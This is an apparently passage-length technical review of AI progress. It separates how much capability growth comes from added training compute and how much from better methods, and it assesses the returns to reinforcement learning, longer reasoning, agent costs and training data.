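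*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic studies trail the best available, checks the ECI against Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. In Elo, the gap grew by 28.8 points a year. This is easy to interpret, because a model with a lead of that size should win about 54% of comparisons. But the odds apply only to the contest that produced them. The better player wins more reliably at chess than at backgammon, for example, and a model isn't 1,000 times better at medicine because people prefer its answers 1,000 times out of 1,001.

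Human working time is easier to relate to jobs. It has a zero and a fixed unit, but hours can't be added up when they measure difficulty instead of labour. A thousand separate one-hour problems take a thousand hours of labour, but METR still counts them as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could share them out. The measurement also depends on who does the work. A task that METR rates at two hours takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project would be faster.

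Psychologists who study tests often find that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the question. If so, part of the exponential trend in time horizons reflects how long people take on harder tasks rather than how fast AI improves, and the logarithm of the horizon is a closer measure of ability. Either way, measuring ability in hours gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just over five hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. In hours, that update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, while on the ECI it was worth 5 points. Hours make more sense as a measure of how much labour AI might replace.

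The cost in money of getting a job done to the standard a person would meet measures that more directly. Suppose a person charges $400 for a report, and an AI agent's attempt costs $20 plus $100 for someone to check it. If half the attempts succeed and the agent can retry after a failure, an acceptable report costs $240 on average. At a success rate of 90% it costs $133, and at 99% it costs $121. The last improvement cuts failures to a tenth but saves only $12, because most of the remaining cost is checking. If the agent became reliable enough to need no checking, the cost would fall to about $20.

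## How much progress comes from added compute and how much from better methods

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by using the same compute better. If most of the progress so far came from added compute, Ord's worry that inputs can't keep multiplying is serious. If most of it came from better methods, capability can keep rising even while training runs hardly grow, and past progress is weak evidence about the returns to compute.

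In the earlier straight-line example, a tenfold rise in compute adds one point, and better methods raise the yearly gain from 0.6 points to 1.08. Anyone who ignored better methods would credit the whole 1.08 to compute and conclude that a tenfold rise adds 1.8 points.

### Two causes that rise together

The obvious remedy is to estimate both effects at once. Let *b* be the points that each tenfold rise in compute adds, and *g* the points that better methods add each year:

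y = b × log₁₀ C + g × t

If compute quadruples every year, log₁₀ C is a constant plus 0.6t, so

y = constant + (0.6b + g) × t

We can estimate only the sum 0.6b + g from the historical record. All four rows of the table fit that history, but they give very different forecasts for what happens if compute stops growing.

| Points per tenfold rise in compute (b) | Points a year from methods (g) | Yearly rise so far | Yearly rise if compute stops growing |
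|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more years of the same steady growth wouldn't solve it. The real record is close to the example. Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on this.

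OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Such a break in the trend would help separate the effects of compute and better methods if only one had jumped, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that both jumped together. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and enlarged its training runs within a few months. gw presents this as a default hypothesis rather than an established fact.

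Researchers can control for release date by comparing models that came out at about the same time but used different amounts of compute. But developers who can afford more compute probably also have better engineers and better data, so the comparison has to control for the developer too. Otherwise, it would attribute some of the benefit of those engineers and data to compute.

### What 809 models show

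Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, with scores corrected for lucky guesses. They worked out training compute from each model's parameters and tokens, and fitted

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

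where *s* is the score as a fraction. The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole field, and divides the two and a half years into three parts. The developer effect captures what one company does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder belongs to the individual model.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. This raises a score of 30% to 49% (odds of 0.43 to 0.94) and a score of 80% to 90% (odds of 4 to 8.8). The same tenfold increase therefore adds 19 percentage points to the weaker model's score and 10 to the stronger model's.

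To find out what drove improvement in the best models, Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated compute rose nearly 5,000-fold.

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
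| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. Mertens and colleagues split each model's performance into the same four parts and attributed 77% to compute for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. They base their headline figure of 80–90% at the frontier on these shares. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

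Shared methods made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last. The differences between models were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. That gap widens to 186-fold on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, so some of it may come from specialisation.

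Better methods mattered most in small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Training small models to imitate large ones can account for part of a fall like this, because the large model's compute is not counted in the small model's total.

The frontier result is shakier than the size of the dataset suggests, because Llama 2 70B wasn't the best model of its time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by Ord's figure it used about 25 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Compute grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B.

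The other end of the comparison is uncertain too, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. The value in the data, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The −1.3 in the table means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected for that much compute. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but an overestimate of its compute would give the same result. They repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute estimates came from this website, and scaling remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

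The estimates also vary considerably with the choice of models. The last column below shows each period effect as an efficiency gain, calculated by dividing the effect by the slope and raising 10 to that power.

| Models included | Number | Log-odds per tenfold rise in compute | Shared gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
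| Main developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Main developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The last row is the most relevant to frontier models. At that slope, the 5,000-fold rise in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or roughly 70%. The true share may be higher, because errors in the compute estimates flatten a fitted slope, and these errors are most common for large models. Compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier in this period, but these data aren't enough to distinguish a 70% share from a 90% share.

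### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ FLOP

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of Anthropic's Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that set new performance records. He attributed this to rapid progress in methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he believes such progress has been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run.

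*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks some were below 10²⁶. Anthropic says outsiders usually overestimate its training compute, which is another reason to be careful with the estimates for closed models that Mertens and colleagues had to use.

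The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the share of progress due to better methods depends on both how fast methods improve and how fast compute grows. The next table shows that share, measured on a logarithmic scale of effective compute.

| Yearly growth in the compute of a training run | Share owed to methods if they improve threefold a year | Share if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
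| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 61% | 72% |
| 4-fold | 44% | 56% |
| 200-fold | 17% | 25% |

The bottom row roughly matches the pace of growth between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 in Mertens's data. If Anthropic's training runs have grown only slowly, the company is near the top of the table. Better methods could then account for most of its progress in 2026, even if methods improved no faster than before and a tenfold rise in compute helped as much as ever. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress due to better methods at perhaps 60% or 80%.

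Reinforcement learning explains some of the remaining difference. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their regression because they had no data on the compute these models use while they reason. When they added the ten excluded models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the main factor. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, so the regression leaves out some of the most important new methods.

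Anthropic's models show that capability can improve without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4.5, released in the same month as 3.7 Sonnet, scored 137. Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the three-point gap between 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 means little, but the ten-point gain within the Sonnet series is stronger evidence of a real difference.

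What counts as compute also matters. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the compute used to serve customers. But if a company runs a thousand experiments to find a better method, none of these regressions include the compute those experiments used. The final model looks more efficient, and the analyst credits the method. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that a single training run can stay fairly small, but much weaker evidence that progress would continue if a company's total compute stopped growing.

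### How fast methods improve

For years the standard estimate came from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell to about a third each year, a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Ho and colleagues later used their merged benchmark scale to estimate a gain of about sixfold a year.

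MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits a trend to the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute up to that time, and it includes gains from training after pretraining. This measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a result falls once someone has achieved it. A critic replied that the estimate depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for poor methods. Comparing later, more efficient models with such inefficient ones exaggerates the progress. The critic expected that without these two models the method would give something close to the older estimates.

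At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have been modest. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer, they increased training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year. This figure leaves out several things other estimates include, such as better training data and the use of large models to teach small ones.

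*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply, compares models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible way to continue a short description. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. It did this without copying a larger model, even though it divided its compute between parameters and data by the older, worse rule. Nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains the advantage.

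Better data is a plausible explanation. To separate the effects of data and model design, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. This avoids the identification problem, since a 2019 recipe can train on 2025 text with any amount of compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Over six years, the gain from recipes is about 24% a year, close to the 30% in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*. The experiment's limitation is its scale, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶.

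| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | learning algorithm only, without the Transformer | 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | data and model recipes together, small models | 1.9-fold |
| Ho's 2024 study | pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | methods shared across developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | merged benchmarks | about 6-fold |
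| MIRI | cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The Patel and Han figure assumes that the two gains multiply, and the Mertens figure spreads the 7.5-fold gain over the 1.6 years between the middles of the periods. The estimates in the table differ mostly because they count different things. For the best models, a gain between threefold and sixfold seems reasonable, though Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies.

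### Methods that change the exponent

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold figure and at first found very few. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, including the optimizer and the method for tracking word order. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlap, so a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that innovations they hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold, so at small scale they could explain less than 100-fold in total.

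Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose the reducible loss follows the power law a / C^k. A method can lower the constant *a*, in which case it saves the same share of compute at every scale. Or it can raise the exponent *k*. If the new exponent is *k′* and the two methods are equally good at C = 1, they reach the same loss when the new method uses C^(k/k′) instead of C. The saving is then

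C / C^(k/k′) = C^(1 − k/k′)

which keeps growing as *C* grows. The table uses invented numbers. The old method has an exponent of 0.15, one new method is three times as efficient with the same exponent, and another has an exponent of 0.20.

| Reducible loss | Compute with the old method | With a better constant | With a better exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
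| 0.06 | 100 million | 33 million | 1 million |

In a small experiment the better exponent looks worthless. At the bottom of the table it saves 99% of the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the 2017 Transformer over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grows with scale. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. The other large change was the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla rule. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but their performance diverges as models grow.

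Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since 2023 models were thousands of times larger than those in the experiment. It also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

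Ord's claim that better methods don't change the exponent therefore looks wrong about the most important method of the period. The claim fits the evidence from later years better. A Transformer with four of its main components reverted to early designs had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, and the choice between two common optimizers did not change the exponent. Mertens and colleagues also found no significant change in the slope on compute between 2022 and 2025, though their estimates are too noisy to rule out a moderate change. Neither study covers reinforcement learning.

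Ord's larger point holds even where he is wrong, because a power law with a higher exponent still has diminishing returns. Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute with an exponent of 0.15, and 32 times with an exponent of 0.20.

With methods of this kind, there is also no clean way to divide the credit between compute and methods. In the table, a developer who switches from the old method to the one with the better exponent, and from 1 unit of compute to 1,000, gets the same result as the old method would give with 10,000 units. By the usual accounting, compute contributed a factor of 1,000 and the method a factor of 10, but the method would have contributed nothing without the added compute.

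The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. If training runs keep growing but nobody improves the Transformer, it still appears to become more efficient every year relative to the LSTM, while progress relative to the Transformer itself would be zero.

The forecast that progress would continue at 44% of its former speed if compute stopped growing was based on methods still improving threefold a year. If half of that improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from existing methods becoming more effective in larger training runs, methods would improve only 1.7-fold a year without compute growth, and progress would continue at 22% of its former speed.

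## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have greatly increased the compute they use outside pretraining, both to train models for longer by reinforcement learning and to let finished models reason at length or try a problem many times. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced the company's first reasoning model, o1. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, against the compute used in training in one chart and the compute used in answering in another. In both charts, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold rise in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

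OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more training and from about 20% to 80% with more reasoning. Neither line can stay straight for long, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to try again. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − q and fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

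1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of success, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand give 99.996%.

Progress is much slower on a set of problems of mixed difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the problems, a 1% chance on a quarter, a 0.1% chance on an eighth, and so on.

| Attempts per problem | Chance that a problem with q = 1% is still unsolved | Share of the mixed set still unsolved |
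|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 8% |

From ten attempts on, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of problems left unsolved, a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. The easy problems are solved early, and another attempt helps least on those that remain. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this pattern appears when the hardest problems also thin out as a power law. When they checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the pooled result followed a power law.

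Repeated attempts can make a weak model much more useful. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. A smaller model with more attempts can also beat a larger one that uses the same inference compute. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one this way on mathematics, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming.

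The software result depended on automatic tests that could identify a working repair. On mathematics problems without such a checker, the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote fails when the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one.

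o1 gained more from selection. Its AIME accuracy was 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000. A version trained further for programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points by choosing which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without any selection. In that case the contest's own grader did the checking.

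### How far one training run can go

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as those for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for an hour. In most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each of a batch of mathematics problems. A checker marked the answers, and training made the successful ones more likely. The researchers tracked the pass rate *R* on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back, and fitted

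R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a tenfold rise in compute. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

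Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences had been disrupting the training. A better loss function (the formula that turns rewards into adjustments to the model), larger batches, a larger model, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first, so a developer who ran only a short test would have rejected both.

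Other choices mainly changed how fast the model improved. These included how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale rewards, which problems to repeat, and how to keep some chips generating answers while others updated the model. But the choices that affect speed aren't cleanly separated from those that affect the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, even the one with the older loss function.

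Each curve holds for one model and one set of problems, here about 53,000 that the model saw repeatedly. A developer who reaches the ceiling can move to a larger model. Khatri and colleagues did this with a version of Llama 4, which outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used. Returns across a series of such runs could be much better than those at the flat end of any one curve.

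### Better odds or new abilities

A higher pass rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often solves ones it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. If training had added abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original however large *k* became.

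Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had only a few attempts per problem. The originals caught up and then solved more as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

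The formula for repeated attempts helps explain the result. Training compares each answer with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. With 16 answers per problem, a problem with q = 1% gives at least one success in about 15% of groups. At q = 0.01%, that falls to 0.16%. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a remedy for problems slightly too hard for the model: a teacher gives small hints until some attempts succeed.

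Later experiments support Yue's team's account of much of the gain, but not all of it. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 grade-school problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. Before this training, it could already solve all 29 within 64 varied attempts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising.

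*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the trained model solved some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. It stopped solving a larger number, so the average fell despite the gains. A falling average therefore can't rule out new abilities. However, 256 failures don't prove that the original model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row 77% of the time.

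The distinction between gaining new abilities and becoming more reliable at existing ones matters less for long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts to finish once. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it finishes 37% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model can now finish a task that it could not have finished before in any feasible number of attempts.

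Longer reasoning differs from repeated attempts because later steps can use earlier results and correct mistakes. One can test whether longer reasoning extends what a model can do by spending the same number of tokens on one long answer and on many short ones. If the long answer solves problems that the short ones almost never solve, longer reasoning has done more than raise the chance of success on problems the model could already solve.

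### Ord's exchange rates

Ord used the o1 charts to estimate how much reinforcement-learning compute it takes to replace inference compute. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute. At the slope of the training chart, the same gain would take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. In a later OpenAI chart, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000 times, which fits this estimate fairly well.

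He combined this with earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

In his view, scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile only because it started with so little compute. The table shows how total compute rises as reinforcement learning compute grows, with pretraining compute set at 1.

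| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to the point described in the third row. He expected most gains beyond that point to come from longer reasoning, which a developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

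Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few points on an unlabelled chart can't support such precise ratios. The slope also depends on the training method. In Khatri's comparison, the slope for the best recipe was more than twice as steep as for a common older one, though with far less compute than o1 used. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total cost.

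Ord explained the poor slope by pointing out that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per operation, often one mark for a whole answer. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, a forum copy of the essay, objected that a constant loss of efficiency would only move the curve sideways, and that the slope changes only if efficiency falls as training goes on. The commenter suggested that it does fall, partly because answers get longer and a single mark then covers more tokens. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation and pointed to the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, in which answers lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope.

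The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining does for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. On the commenter's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute instead of a million. The estimates vary so widely that the million-fold figure is a weak basis for a forecast, but they all imply that reinforcement learning gains less from added compute than pretraining does.

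Another commenter argued that Ord had missed the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which extra reasoning stops helping. Epoch AI similarly notes that models trained this way can do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Ord replied that the gains still depend on paying for longer reasoning.

Even at Ord's rates, more training can take less compute than longer reasoning for a widely used model. He equates ten times the reinforcement learning with about three times the reasoning tokens. Raising reinforcement learning from a tenth of pretraining compute to the same amount adds 0.9 of a pretraining run, while tripling the tokens adds twice the compute already used for inference. Training therefore takes less compute if existing inference uses more than 0.45 of a pretraining run. For the next tenfold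 increase in reinforcement learning, the threshold is 4.5 pretraining runs, which only a developer with very heavy use would exceed.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

If longer tasks need ever more reasoning, AI agents might become too expensive to use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to divide the cost of reaching each horizon by its length in human working time.

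| | Cost per human hour on shorter tasks | Near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, and Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He cautioned that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's prices, so their true costs might be several times lower.

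Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more compute on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. An agent that does a ten-hour task for ten times the cost of a one-hour task is no more expensive per hour of work. Developers approach a limit only if the agent's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

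*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* compares the cost of AI runs with the cost of human work in METR's data. Successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of the human price, and that share did not trend upward as models improved. The horizon still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was limited to 1/32 of the human cost. The paper also criticizes Ord's method for dividing the budget needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so Ord may divide a budget that has to cover a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

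Actual spending on tasks is the better guide to the trend, though successful runs tend to cost less than failed ones. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3 but left most other models' costs largely unchanged.

Costs can still rise steeply beyond the horizon. *Agent economics* models the success rate as halving each time a task lengthens by one horizon, which doubles the expected number of attempts. If one attempt costs 3% of the human price and detecting failures costs nothing, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about five times its horizon. Making attempts ten times cheaper raises that limit to only about eight times the horizon. A longer horizon therefore helps more than cheaper attempts, and retries would help even less on tasks that an agent fails every time.

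*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching any fixed level of performance fell fast, although much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Epoch AI estimates that the price falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

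Models released since then show the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. This result goes against Ord's expectation that gains would need ever longer reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had also improved the model's pretraining. The cost per task hardly changed, since OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra.

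Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a broader index at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol's list price per token was a fifth of Astra's, so most of the saving came from cheaper tokens rather than shorter reasoning. Prices include a profit margin, so the compute used per task may have fallen by less. According to Epoch AI, small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the cost of equally good work has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of an equal score.

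## Whether capability needs exponentially more training data

Developers can buy more chips for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but they can't easily buy more human writing. If each further gain takes many times more data, data could run short before compute does. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is the paper people cite most often for the claim that AI needs exponentially more data. It covers tests of 34 models that connect pictures with words. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and the other 24 generate images from text. The models had trained on five public collections, which ranged from about 3 million to about 400 million captioned images.

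The researchers listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. Most were objects, such as goldfish, and some were scenes or activities. To measure how often a concept appeared in a collection, they counted the examples where the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. Counting captions alone would have misled them, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture shared no listed concept.

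In all 16 comparisons, performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times it appeared in the training data. The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

### How often a model has to meet something

The result is a correlation across different concepts within one collection. Photographs of goldfish may be easier to recognise than photographs of wormsnakes for reasons unrelated to the number of photographs of each. The result also concerns recognising named things, which is a small part of general capability.

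*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives more direct evidence for language. The researchers inserted invented facts into the training text of small language models and varied how often each fact appeared. Accuracy on questions about a fact rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures, roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, and levelled off at around 1,000. So each extra exposure helps less, until the model has learned the fact and needs no more examples of it.

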